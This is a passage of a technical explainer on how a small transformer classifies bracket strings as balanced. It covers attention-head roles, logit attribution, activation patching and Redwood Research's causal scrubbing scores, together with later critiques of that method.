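At position 1 both tests use p_1 = 1/2, and both pass. The equal-count branch rejects strings with unequal counts whatever the horizon branch does. An ideal network that used the adjusted share would therefore still classify every string correctly.

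Although the correction never changes the result for an equal-count string, it does weaken the signal. Some rearranging gives

p_adj − 1/2 = (p_suffix − 1/2) · (1 − bn/(q − 1)).

At position 4 of `())(()`, the prefix `())` has a share of 1/3 and the suffix `(()` has a share of 2/3. If b were 0.2, the adjusted share would be 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.6. Position 4 would still fail, but with a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 0.33.

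The coefficient shrinks more near the end of a string, where earlier brackets far outnumber later ones. For example, if each earlier bracket gets one-twentieth of the weight of a later one in a 40-bracket string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, the coefficient shrinks by about 5 percent at position 4 and by about 41 percent at position 38.

### When head 2.1 misses a horizon failure

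With unequal counts, the adjusted test and the true test can disagree. Consider `)))))(`. Its last bracket is an opening one, so p_6 = 1, the largest value possible, and a head that followed the true horizon test would detect the failure easily. But the five brackets before it are all closing, so p_prefix = 0 and

p_adj = b × 0 + (1 − b) × 1 = 1 − b.

If b is at least one half, the adjusted share is at most one half and the position passes. The condition b < 5/6 allows this. b is at least one half if head 0.0 gives each earlier bracket at least a fifth of the weight it gives the last one. In a string of 39 closing brackets followed by an opening one, a thirty-ninth of that weight is enough. Head 2.1 may then write nothing that marks the string as unbalanced, even though the string fails the horizon test as badly as it can at that position.

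The network can still reject `)))))(`, because only one of the string's six brackets is an opening bracket and the first is a closing bracket. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry both facts.

The Redwood team saw this pattern in the trained network. Head 2.1 gave no clear "unbalanced" signal for many strings ending in an opening bracket, and these strings often had far more closing than opening brackets. The largest adjusted share in a string matched the head's direct effect on the answer much better than the largest true share did. This is good evidence that the adjustment captures something real about the network, although the adjustment still treats attention within the prefix and within the suffix as perfectly even.

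A position can also pass the true test and fail the adjusted one. This happens only when the prefix has enough extra opening brackets to pull p_adj above one half. The full-string share p_1 gives the prefix even more weight, so p_1 must also be above one half. The string therefore fails both the equal-count test and the horizon test at position 1, so an alarm from head 2.1 is correct even if it comes from a position that should have passed.

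### What head 2.1 reads

The input to head 2.1 is the least certain part of the account, and the Redwood team calls its own explanation of that input especially vague. The head reads the residual stream after two full layers. At each position, that vector is the sum of the starting token and position vectors, the outputs of four heads and the outputs of two MLPs. Under the team's explanation, this sum should contain a signal for "p_i is above one half". The team suggested testing how particular neurons produce the signal but did not do so.

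Some evidence goes against the simple version of the claim. Head 2.1 can pick up signs of an unbalanced string at positions that pass the true horizon test, and the adjusted share accounts for only some of these. The team also found that the end token, which isn't a bracket and has no open proportion, carries some information about the last bracket. This information is useful because any string ending in an opening bracket is unbalanced, but it reaches head 2.1 by a route that the simple version doesn't include.

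Small errors matter more here than in the equal-count branch because head 2.1 responds to any failure. If each of 40 positions independently gave a false signal 1 percent of the time, about a third of balanced strings would contain at least one. So a description of the signal must be very accurate at each position to predict the head's output for the whole string.

The branches also overlap. The Redwood team has initial evidence that head 1.1, which has no role in the main account, detects some horizon failures and copies that information to position 1. Head 2.0 can then carry it to the start token along with the equal-count result. On `())(()`, head 2.0 might therefore also push towards "unbalanced", instead of adding 1 towards "balanced" as it does in the trace. The network would still reject the string for its horizon failure at position 4, but part of that signal would arrive through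 the equal-count branch.

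## How was the mechanism found?

The Redwood team first analysed the network in unpublished work, so no public record shows the order of its discoveries. ARENA's exercises work backwards from the network's output to the input brackets, and the team's published measurements fit that order. A reader with the ARENA checkpoint and a few thousand labelled strings can repeat the procedure by finding the components that directly affect the output, seeing which strings make them do so, tracing their inputs back, and then changing those inputs to check that the output changes as predicted.

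Working backward from the output narrows the search, because the final linear map uses the vector at only one of the network's 42 positions, the start token. That vector is the sum of ten terms: its initial value, the outputs of six heads and the outputs of three MLPs.

### Step 1: measure what each component adds to the answer

Logit attribution estimates how much each of the ten terms pushes the network towards one label. Let u be the linear map's weight vector for the "unbalanced" logit minus its weight vector for the "balanced" one. Without the final layer norm, each term c would contribute exactly u · c to the difference between the two logits, and the ten contributions would add up to that difference, apart from a constant.

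The final layer norm complicates this because it divides the vector by σ, the spread of its 56 numbers, and σ depends on all ten terms together. The simpler version of attribution, which ARENA uses, needs a linear approximation to layer norm. One common choice is to hold σ fixed at its value for the string in question. Term c then contributes

u · (γ ⊙ (c − c̄)) / σ,

where c̄ is the average of the numbers in c, γ is layer norm's learned scale, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

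arena-in-12-weeks warns that linearising layer norm can hide a path that matters or exaggerate one that barely matters. A simplified layer norm that only divides a vector by its length can show both errors. Suppose the other nine terms add up to a vector of length 3 pointing along u, so the score after division is 3/3 = 1.

- A head writes a vector of length 4 at right angles to u. The total now has length 5, and the score falls to 3/5. The head has lowered the score by 0.4, but its attribution is zero because it wrote nothing along u.
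- A head writes a vector of length 2 along u. The total again has length 5, and attribution credits the head with 2/5. But the score is 1 with or without the head.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the linear estimate's error in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For each attention head, they compared the estimate with the exact direct effect, which they calculated by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and running layer norm again. Over 1,000 text sequences, the gap averaged 49 percent of the average effect. It fell to zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without layer norm.

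The Redwood team avoided the approximation. Write x for a head's output at the start token, y for the sum of the other nine terms, and f for the final layer norm and linear map together. The team defined the head's attribution as

A(x) = the average of f(x + y′),

where each y′ is the sum of the other nine terms on a randomly chosen string. Every evaluation goes through the real layer norm. The drawback is that most of the combinations x + y′ never occur in a real run. On a string with too many closing brackets, heads 1.0 and 2.0 should both push towards "unbalanced", but A(x) combines head 2.0's output on that string with head 1.0's output on others. It therefore measures the effect of the head's output alongside typical values of the other terms, which may differ from its effect on the string itself.

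The choice made little difference for this network, since the team got similar results when it linearised layer norm. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) also found that a linear read-out of neurons' contributions differed only in magnitude from a method that kept layer norm. An average error of 49 percent is compatible with that finding, because an estimate can be 50 percent too large and still have the right sign. The next step depends mostly on signs and on how strings cluster, so linearisation is probably a smaller problem for the bracket network than the GPT-2 figure suggests.

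Attribution also measures only direct effects, which is a more important limit. Head 0.0 writes at the bracket positions, and none of that output goes directly to the final map. A researcher using only attribution would find heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 but miss head 0.0, which measures the brackets.

### Step 2: sort the strings by the test they fail

A large attribution shows that a head affects the answer, but not what the head responds to. The Redwood team therefore ran the network on random strings and plotted each as a point, with head 2.0's attribution on the horizontal axis and head 2.1's on the vertical. Positive values favour "balanced". If each head performed its own test perfectly, the strings would form four clusters.

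| Strings | Expected from head 2.0 | Expected from head 2.1 | What the plot showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every test | balanced | balanced | as expected |
| Fail only the equal-count branch | unbalanced | balanced | as expected |
| Fail only the horizon test | balanced | unbalanced | head 2.0 favoured "unbalanced" for about half |
| Fail both | unbalanced | unbalanced | head 2.1 sometimes favoured "balanced" |

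Anyone repeating this should use the difference between the logits as the output of f. The Redwood team describes that output as the log-probability of "balanced", but a log-probability cannot be positive, and the team's plot has points on both sides of zero.

The third row shows that head 2.0 detects something besides unequal counts. Part of this is whether the first bracket is an opening one, because equal counts and an opening first bracket together predicted the head's output more cleanly than equal counts alone.

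It is less clear whether the first bracket explains the third row itself. According to the team's description, the strings in that row had passed the combined check, so they all started with an opening bracket. In that case, information about the horizon failure must have reached head 2.0 by another route, and the path through head 1.1 is the best candidate. But "about half" is close to 52.5 percent, the share of unbalanced equal-count strings of length 40 that start with a closing bracket. If the plot grouped the strings by equal counts alone, the first bracket could explain most of the discrepancy.

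ARENA's version of the plot, which shows 3,604 strings, helps a little because it leaves out those that start with a closing bracket. Its axes run the other way, so positive values favour "unbalanced", and balanced strings lie near the origin. Strings with unequal counts spread mainly along head 2.0's axis and horizon failures mainly along head 2.1's, while both heads push strings that fail both tests towards "unbalanced". arena-in-12-weeks still describes the two heads' roles as overlapping when strings that start with a closing bracket are left out, so the first bracket can't be the source of that overlap.

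The exclusion makes the plot easier to read, but it also hides the fact that head 2.0 checks the first bracket.

The adjusted open proportion, which allows for head 0.0's attention to earlier brackets, accounts for much of the mismatch in the fourth row.

All these plots compare a head's output with a label that the researcher chose, and a slightly wrong label can fit almost as well as the right one. The equal-count test and the combined check disagree only on equal-count strings that start with a closing bracket, which make up about 6 percent of 40-bracket strings generated by coin flips. The two give the same label to the other 94 percent, so a researcher couldn't distinguish them by plotting those strings.

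### Step 3: trace each head's input back to the brackets

Once researchers have tentatively assigned a role to a head, they can use its attention pattern to see which positions it reads from. Head 2.0 reads from position 1, and head 2.1 attends mostly to positions that fail the horizon test. The pattern doesn't show what information the head reads there, but researchers can use the head's weights to narrow this down.

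Take head 2.0, and write x for the vector at position 1. If the head puts all its attention there, it adds W_O W_V · LN(x) to the start token, apart from a constant, where W_V and W_O are its value and output matrices. Its contribution along the answer direction u is then

u · (W_O W_V · LN(x)) = v · LN(x), with v = (W_O W_V)ᵀ u.

So v is the direction at position 1 that head 2.0 turns into evidence for "unbalanced". At this stage, the vector at position 1 is the sum of its starting value, four head outputs and two MLP outputs. After linearising the layer norm in front of head 2.0, the researcher can measure each of these seven terms along v, as in step 1 with the ten terms along u.

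The same calculation works for single neurons. Each neuron writes a fixed vector w, multiplied by its activity a, so it contributes a(v · w). Layers 0 and 1 have 112 neurons in total, and plotting each one's contribution against the final elevation of many strings shows which neurons could perform the equal-count test. arena-in-12-weeks describes these neurons' threshold-like responses. Their inputs can be traced to head 0.0, which attends roughly evenly over the string from position 1 and writes opposite directions for the two kinds of bracket.

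The attention pattern shows which stretch head 0.0 averages over, and the written directions show what it averages.

Work on other bracket networks gives strong evidence that attention patterns alone can mislead. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to generate balanced strings with several types of bracket. Networks with at least 97 percent accuracy typically didn't focus their attention on the most recent unmatched opening bracket, though that is a natural method for the task. The researchers also proved that, given a suitable first layer, the second layer can attend perfectly evenly and still make optimal predictions. They criticize reading one head or one weight matrix at a time, and say their criticism doesn't contradict work that traces a whole circuit. The trace from head 2.0 to head 0.0 is work of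 that kind, since it checks what each component writes against what the next one reads.

Neuron plots have a similar weakness, because a network can represent a quantity without its answer depending on that representation. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, showed this for elevation, which they call depth. They trained small transformers to continue balanced strings with 20 or more types of bracket, then fitted a linear map, called a probe, to read depth from the residual stream. In the harder versions of the task, the probe's estimates correlated at about 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the directions it used didn't lower accuracy. Blocking each closing bracket's attention to the opening bracket it had to match lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random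 connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

Those networks still used depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that the depth directions helped determine where the second layer attended. Their task also depends less on depth than a balance check does, since the network must find the type of a particular opening bracket. Still, the experiment shows why a neuron that tracks elevation is only a candidate for part of the mechanism until someone changes its activity and checks whether the network's answer changes.

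The backward trace works less well for head 2.1. The formula for v treats the attention weights as given, which is reasonable for a head that always attends to position 1. But much of head 2.1's effect depends on where it attends, and v doesn't capture how that is determined. A researcher would also have to trace what makes the head attend to a failing position's key.

### Step 4: swap activations and check the answer

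The first three steps use observations to form a hypothesis, which activation patching then tests by intervening on the network. A researcher runs the network on two strings, copies one internal activation from the first run into the second, lets the network continue from there, and records the change in the logits.

The strings `(()())` and `())(()` make a convenient pair. Both have an opening bracket at position 4, where head 0.0 should write a coefficient of −1/3 in the balanced string and 1/3 in the unbalanced one. The account makes three predictions:

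- Copying head 0.0's output at position 4 from the balanced string into the unbalanced one should change the verdict to "balanced", because it removes the only horizon failure.
- Copying it the other way should change the verdict on the balanced string to "unbalanced".
- Copying the output at position 1 should change almost nothing, because the coefficient there is zero in both strings.

If the first swap left the verdict at "unbalanced", some other component, perhaps head 0.1, would have to be detecting the failure as well.

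No result for this simple test seems to have been published. arena-in-12-weeks recommends patching head 0.0 as a check but gives no outcome. The Redwood team did patch one position at a time, and looked for patterns in the strings where this did the most damage. In this way the team discovered that the end token carries information about the last bracket, which neither the attention patterns nor the neuron plots had suggested. For its main test, the team used causal scrubbing, which swaps activations at many places at once.

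A successful patch gives causal evidence only about the strings and the activation involved. If performance drops when a component is removed, that is evidence that the network needs it, and if performance holds up with only the proposed components left, that is evidence that they are enough. Neither result rules out a second mechanism that produces the same answer.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) combines these tests on a larger model that completes bracket strings. The researchers started with interventions instead of attribution. They silenced each of the model's 144 components in turn, then restored components to a silenced model until it recovered 80 percent of the original signal. This can find components that have no direct effect on the answer, such as head 0.0 in the trace of Redwood's network. The researchers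 then used attention patterns, probes, attribution and patching along single paths to assign roles to 26 components.

They also tested those roles by removing the directions that appeared to store the unmatched brackets from the components that wrote them. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 percent to 14.8 percent. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 percent, so the drop came from the particular directions removed. The equivalent experiment on Redwood's network would remove the direction along which head 0.0 writes the open proportion and compare the result with removing random directions.

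## How much of the network's behaviour does the account explain?

Patching one activation tests only one claim in the account of the bracket network. Every claim could pass its own test while the account still left out much of what the network does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test all the claims together and express the result as one number. On the bracket network, a broad version of the account scores 93 percent and the complete version 72 percent, though it is less obvious what those percentages mean.

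### What causal scrubbing swaps

A researcher first writes the explanation as a small diagram, which shows the parts of the network that matter and the feature of the string that each part carries. Two kinds of swap follow from the diagram:

- If a part carries a certain feature, its output on one string should be interchangeable with its output on any other string that has the same value of that feature.
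- If a part doesn't matter, its output on any string at all should do.

The researcher makes all these swaps at random in the same run and measures how well the network performs. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as it did before the swaps. The procedure starts at the network's answer and works backwards, so a more detailed explanation allows more swaps. Under the complete account of the bracket network, the network can compute a single answer using activations from up to 51 strings.

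This test checks only whether strings that agree on a feature are interchangeable at a given point in the network, not how the network represents the feature there.

Researchers often remove a component by setting its output to zero or to its average. Redwood Research argues that either choice replaces the network with a slightly different one. The component may never produce the inserted value, the effect on performance is hard to predict, and the component's normal variation disappears. For example, head 0.0 writes a coefficient of zero at position 1 when a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Setting its output to zero would therefore give the later layers almost exactly the signal for equal counts, whatever the string. Copying the head's output from a random string avoids this problem. The values stay realistic but no longer depend on the string the network is classifying.

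### One string through the first experiment

Experiment 1a tests a simple hypothesis about the last step. Under this hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the equal-count test, head 2.1 carries the result of the horizon test, and no other direct input to the final map matters.

In this example, the reference, the string whose label the scrubbed network has to match, is the balanced string `(()())`. The team picks four other strings at random, subject to the conditions in the table, and runs the network on each of them but never on the reference. The strings shown are examples.

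| Part of the network | What the other string must share with the reference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1.0 | equal counts | `)(()` |
| Head 2.0 | equal counts | `()()` |
| Head 2.1 | passing the horizon test | `()))` |
| Everything else | nothing | `((((` |

The string `()))` has too many closing brackets, but it still qualifies for head 2.1 because no stretch running to its end has more opening than closing brackets. Under the hypothesis, head 2.1 carries only the horizon result, so the extra closing brackets should make no difference.

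The team then takes each head's output at the start token from that head's own run. It takes the other seven terms of the start token's vector from the run on `((((`, adds all the terms, and applies the final layer norm and linear map. Three of the four strings are unbalanced, but the hypothesis predicts that the answer will be "balanced", as it is for `(()())`.

The prediction would probably fail in this example because `)(()` has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but starts with a closing bracket, which head 1.0 uses as evidence of imbalance. Experiment 1b fixes the hypothesis by adding the first-bracket test, so strings like `)(()` can no longer replace a balanced reference at heads 1.0 and 2.0.

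For an unbalanced reference such as `())(()`, which fails only the horizon test, head 2.1's output must come from another string that fails it.

### From loss to a percentage

The team repeated this procedure for 2,000 scrubbed inputs, drawn from 100,000 random strings, and averaged the loss. It then placed that average between two end points. The intact network has a loss of 0.0003. If its answers are shuffled among the strings, so that each string gets the answer for some other string, the loss is 4.30. For a scrubbed network with loss L,

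loss recovered = 1 − (L − 0.0003) / (4.30 − 0.0003).

A score of 100 percent means that scrubbing did not worsen the network's performance, and zero means that the scrubbed network did as badly as the shuffled one. The score can also fall below zero.

The shuffled loss is high because the network is so confident. After shuffling, 39 percent of the answers are wrong, and they account for nearly all of the loss. Their average loss is therefore about 4.30/0.39 ≈ 11, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 60,000. Giving both labels equal probability would produce a much lower loss. The team chose the shuffled loss as the end point because it wanted to explain why the network makes its guesses, and a researcher with no explanation would have to treat all the answers as interchangeable. The team also warned that the percentage has little meaning as a fraction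 and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

| Experiment | Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0a | Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| 0b | Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the equal-count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | 1a with the first-bracket test added | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | 1b, with heads 1.0 and 2.0 relying on head 0.0 and the first bracket | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
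| 2b | 2a, with only φ(p) mattering in head 0.0's output | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | 1b, with head 2.1 reading a separate horizon result at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | 3a with the adjusted open proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 3c | 3a, with the signal at each position split into its sources | 0.69 | 84% | 87% |
| 3d | 3a, with part of the signal at each position treated as irrelevant | 0.81 | 81% | 87% |
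| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The standard errors of the scrubbed losses run from 0.03 to 0.07, or roughly one to two percentage points of loss recovered.

### How well the equal-count branch holds up

Adding the first-bracket test raises the score from 88 to 93 percent. Most of the gain comes from balanced strings, whose average loss falls from 1.31 to 0.65, while the loss on unbalanced strings falls only from 0.25 to 0.18. This fits the example above, where a string starting with a closing bracket spoils the answer for a balanced reference.

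As a rough estimate, if the unbalanced strings in the data were like sequences of 40 coin flips, about 13 percent of the equal-count strings would start with a closing bracket. Experiment 1a draws separate strings for heads 1.0 and 2.0, so about a quarter of its balanced references would get at least one such string.

Experiment 2a tests where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information. Each head now runs on a mixture of inputs from different strings. Head 0.0's output at position 1 comes from a string with the right result on the combined equal-count and first-bracket check, the token vector at position 1 comes from a string with the right first bracket, and the remaining inputs come from a random string. The score falls back to 88 percent.

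That figure alone is weak evidence about head 0.0, because head 2.1 and the first bracket still carry correct information. The team therefore ran a control in which head 0.0's output also came from a random string, and the control recovered 84 percent. The four-point gap between the two scores is the evidence for head 0.0's part in this branch. The gap is unlikely to be due to sampling error alone, but it is small given the head's central role in the account.

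Experiment 2b tests how head 0.0 encodes the open proportion. The team split the head's output into φ(p), the part predicted from the open proportion, and a remainder. It then took the remainder from any string at all. The score hardly moved, so the useful information does seem to lie along the predicted line. (The team's table gives a loss of 0.53 and its text 0.56, but both are within a standard error of the 0.55 in experiment 2a.)

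The result doesn't show that head 0.0 measures the proportion accurately. The team points out that an error about which proportion the head writes for each string would already have lowered the score in experiment 2a. The swaps also require only that both strings pass the combined check or both fail it. The φ for a string with 21 opening brackets out of 40 can replace the φ for one with 35, since both strings fail. A network that distinguished these proportions finely could therefore get the same score as one that only detected "not one half".

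Part of the drop from 93 to 88 percent probably comes from the path through head 1.1, which seems to carry information about some horizon failures to head 2.0. Experiments 2a and 2b treat this path as unimportant, so they feed it random strings. Head 2.0 can then receive a sign of a horizon failure unrelated to the reference.

### Why one position can flip the verdict

Head 2.1 is harder to explain. In experiment 1b, its whole output comes from one string, so its inputs at different positions are consistent with each other. Experiment 3a instead takes the input at each position from a separate string, which only has to match the chosen string on whether that position passes the horizon test.

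The team added some restrictions to avoid absurd combinations. It fixed the string length in advance and used only strings long enough to have a bracket at the relevant position. At the end token, it required agreement on the last bracket, which lowered the loss by about two standard errors.

Even so, the score is only 77 percent. The scrubbed network classifies almost every string as unbalanced, so nearly all of its loss comes from balanced strings. These make up about 26 percent of the data and have an average loss of 3.61, so they contribute 0.94 of the total loss of 0.97. The average loss on unbalanced strings is roughly 0.04.

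Suppose the reference is `(()())`, which passes the horizon test at position 5, and the team needs an input that also passes there. `((((()` qualifies because exactly half of its last two brackets, `()`, are opening brackets. But head 0.0 also gives some attention to the four opening brackets before them, so the share it writes is above one half, and the later layers can treat the position as a failure.

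This false alarm causes no error in its own string, because `((((()` is unbalanced anyway. In the scrubbed network, the same vector sits among positions from other strings, which may all show no failure. Head 2.1 responds to a single failure, so that one vector can change the output from a confident "balanced" to a confident "unbalanced".

A 40-bracket string offers 40 chances for this to happen, so even rare false alarms can spoil many balanced strings.

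Experiment 3b replaces the true share with the adjusted open proportion, which allows for head 0.0's attention to earlier brackets. Position 5 of `((((()` fails the adjusted test, so it can no longer replace a passing position. The score rises to 84 percent, and the gain comes from the balanced strings, as expected if the adjustment removes false alarms. The same change made no significant difference in experiment 1b, where the loss went from 0.30 to 0.33. In that experiment, head 2.1's input came from one intact string, so false alarms from unbalanced strings couldn't get mixed into a balanced one.

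Experiment 4 combines the detailed hypotheses for both branches and recovers 72 percent. The Redwood team notes that the experiment's loss of 1.22 is about the sum of the losses in experiments 2b and 3b, which is 1.21. But both of those losses include the 0.30 from experiment 1b. Counting the 0.30 only once and adding the separate increases from the two refinements, 0.23 and 0.38, gives 0.91. The loss when the branches are tested together is about 0.3 higher than this, so small errors in the two halves of the account seem to compound.

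### How a more specific claim got a higher score

A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, so it would normally do no better than a vaguer one. In experiments 3c and 3d, however, the more specific hypothesis did better.

Both start from experiment 3a and examine the terms that add up to the vector head 2.1 reads at each position. Under the account, the outputs of the layer 0 heads, the layer 0 MLP and the layer 1 MLP matter, while the starting vector and the outputs of the layer 1 heads shouldn't.

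- In experiment 3d, the three relevant terms come together from one string that agrees on the horizon result at that position, and the rest comes from a random string. The score rises from 77 to 81 percent.
- In experiment 3c, each of the three relevant terms comes from its own agreeing string, and the rest again comes from a random one. The score rises to 84 percent.

The extra detail did not make the account more accurate. When the whole vector comes from one string, it keeps any misleading evidence of imbalance from that string. Taking the terms from several strings tends to dilute this evidence, because a misleading term from one string is usually added to harmless terms from the others, and the sum may be too weak to make the network classify the input as unbalanced.

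An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 3 percent of the permitted strings carry misleading evidence at a given position, spread equally over four terms, and that head 2.1 responds only if at least three of the four terms carry it. If all four terms come from the same string, head 2.1 raises a false alarm at that position 3 percent of the time. If they come from four different strings, it does so about 0.01 percent of the time. Over 40 positions, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 70 percent to 0.4 percent.

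Redwood Research explains the general problem using variance. If two terms each have variance v and their correlation is r, their sum has variance 2v(1 + r). Drawing the terms independently makes r zero. If they are positively correlated in the real network, their sum therefore varies less in the scrubbed network, and where that variation was harmful, the scrubbed network performs better than it should.

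The team concluded that the gains in experiments 3c and 3d weren't legitimate, because a hypothesis that allows the terms to come from different strings also allows them to come from the same string. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the most damaging swaps that the hypothesis permits. Here the adversary would take all the terms at a position from the same string, which turns both experiments back into experiment 3a, with its result of 77 percent.

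*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) later used a similar adversary to divide the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into small pieces. For any given input, the model should need only a few pieces, and removing any combination of the others should leave its output unchanged. An earlier version of the approach checked this with random removals. Bushnaq and colleagues instead chose removals designed to destroy the model's behaviour, and trained the pieces to withstand them. They were looking for parts to explain, while the Redwood team was testing a finished explanation, but in both cases random sampling can miss the most damaging combinations.

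### Worse than a constant guess

The most damaging comparison came from the Redwood team itself, in a comment under its results. About 26 percent of the strings are balanced. A "network" that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 percent would have a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573.

The complete account, tested in experiment 4, has a loss of 1.22, more than twice as high. The team said it probably should have included this comparison in the original write-up.

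The constant guess scores 87 percent on the scale of loss recovered. All the experiments on head 2.1's inputs score lower. Experiments 1a, 2a and 2b beat the constant guess by less than two standard errors, so only experiment 1b is clearly better. If zero were set at the constant guess instead of at the shuffled answers, experiment 1b would score 48 percent, experiment 1a 9 percent, and the complete account about −113 percent.

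The team still considers the explanation meaningful. It argues that the network is very confident and that scrubbing preserves much of this confidence, so the scrubbed network incurs a large loss on each mistake. A constant guess avoids such large losses because it is never confident. The team expected the scrubbed network to do much better than the constant guess if its outputs were rescaled by fitting a straight-line correction to its log-probabilities.

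The published accuracies support part of this reply. In experiment 4 the scrubbed network gives the right label 82 percent of the time, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 percent of the time. Suppose someone kept its verdicts but replaced its stated confidence with a flat 82 percent. The loss would then be

−(0.82 ln 0.82 + 0.18 ln 0.18) ≈ 0.47.

This is below 0.573, so the scrubbed verdicts contain information about balance, and overconfidence makes the raw loss worse than a guess. The improvement is modest, though. A correction that used the graded outputs might do better, but the comment gives no result for one.

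Another commenter replied that researchers shouldn't expect others to care about scores worse than a constant guess without a very thorough justification. That seems fair for the headline score. The comparisons between experiments are more reliable, because each pair uses the same data and scale. The first-bracket test and the adjusted proportion both improved the score, and the losses on balanced strings support the explanations for these improvements.

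### Errors that a good score can hide

Experiment 1a shows why a high score isn't enough. It scored 88 percent, and the team remarks that this result alone wouldn't have revealed the missing first-bracket test. The equal-count test and the combined check agree on too many strings. More generally, Redwood Research says that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always agree on the data. The team recommends running pairs of experiments that differ in whether they scrub one particular component, to show which swaps lower the score.

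In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) looked for other errors by applying the method to small hand-made programs whose workings they knew. The results were partly reassuring. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tested 24 hypotheses about that order. Correct hypotheses had a loss of zero, and the loss rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong. For comparison, shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2.

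Scheurer and colleagues built false hypotheses that scored 100 percent. In one case, a program had to add up a list of numbers, but its answer was always 2 too high. The last number in the list was either 1 or −1, and the hypothesis wrongly treated it as irrelevant. Replacing that number at random with 1 or −1 left the error at 2 half the time, lowered it to 0 a quarter of the time and raised it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error was still 2, so the hypothesis appeared perfect. They call this cancellation and recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs instead of the average.

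Cancellation of this kind can't have inflated the scores for the bracket network. It happens only when a network makes substantial errors that some swaps can reduce. The bracket network's average loss is 0.0003 and no loss can be negative, so improvements on individual strings could lower the average by at most 0.0003. The washing-out in experiments 3c and 3d is a separate problem, in which the extra swaps repaired damage that scrubbing had caused.

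Averages still don't show where an explanation fails. The 77 percent for experiment 3a is an average over unbalanced strings, which the scrubbed network handles almost perfectly, and balanced ones, on which it does very badly.

The bracket experiments also don't show how the neurons between head 0.0 and the later heads work. They consider only the output of this step, and *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows that the method cannot distinguish two descriptions of a component that always give the same output, even if the steps behind them differ.

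### How researchers have judged the method since

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check whether a proposed circuit causes a behaviour. According to the survey, circuits typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour. The bracket account's 72 percent isn't comparable with that range, because it is a share of loss relative to shuffled answers.

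*Position* (2026) raises an objection that applies to any such score. It argues that researchers who make causal claims about networks should state the assumptions behind their interventions, because a good validation score doesn't test them. For instance, a network may use some information but spread it over many components, so that removing one has no effect. The paper's evidence that researchers fail to state their assumptions comes from one coder's audit of ten deliberately chosen cases, plus further cases coded from abstracts and metadata instead of full texts.

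Some of the sharpest criticism comes from a Redwood Research staff member who is one of the method's authors. In a comment under Redwood's post a few months after publication, they wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret the method's scores. They would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95 percent. With lower scores, they could say only that the explanations were partly correct, and they didn't know whether that was good enough for practical use. The comment gives the scores for the bracket account and a second test case as "numbers like 20% and 50%", well below the published ones, and doesn't explain the difference.

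The second test case was induction, in which a small language model continues a repeated pattern. A simple first hypothesis recovered 35 percent, and the team raised this to 86 percent by allowing for more paths through the model.

In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, said the work's main contribution was negative results about interpretability. These results led the team to abandon interpretability research within months. Shlegeris still considered the measure by far the most reasonable one available, and suggested that few researchers had adopted it partly because it makes their explanations look bad. A commenter replied that it doesn't always do so. They had applied their own version to networks trained on modular arithmetic, and the published explanation held up quite well.

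The author who regretted the early confidence proposed a more practical standard. Researchers could still use loss recovered to search for explanations, but judge each explanation by what it lets them do, such as construct inputs that fool the network.

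## Which strings fool the network, and does the account predict them?

By that standard, researchers have barely tested the account of the bracket network. Nobody seems to have published a misclassified string that they derived from the mechanism. But the account implies where mistakes should occur, and the network's accuracy on random strings limits what they can be.

### The strings Redwood set aside

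The network does worse on the tricky strings in its training data than on random ones, but the Redwood team gives no examples of the tricky strings and no error rate. These strings were chosen because they had fooled other models, so they don't count as failures predicted from this network's mechanism.

The odd-length strings in the training data can never have equal counts of opening and closing brackets, but their counts can differ by only one, while unequal counts in an even-length string differ by at least two. For example, `()` repeated 19 times and followed by one extra closing bracket starts with an opening bracket and passes the horizon test, so only the equal-count test can reject it. Its coefficient at position 1 is −1/39, or about −0.026. The smallest imbalance in a string of 40 brackets gives a coefficient of magnitude 0.05, almost twice as large. The network might also recognise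 odd lengths from the position of the end token, which would make the small coefficient unimportant. The Redwood team doesn't report whether it does.

The team ran causal scrubbing only on random strings, so the loss-recovered scores don't cover the strings most likely to fool the network.

### Where the failure signal is weakest

The hardest unbalanced strings should be those that only the horizon branch can reject. They have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and start with an opening bracket, so heads 1.0 and 2.0 should push the output towards "balanced".

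Suppose that such a string has one extra opening bracket in the last m positions, where m is odd. The open proportion there is

(m + 1)/2m = 1/2 + 1/(2m),

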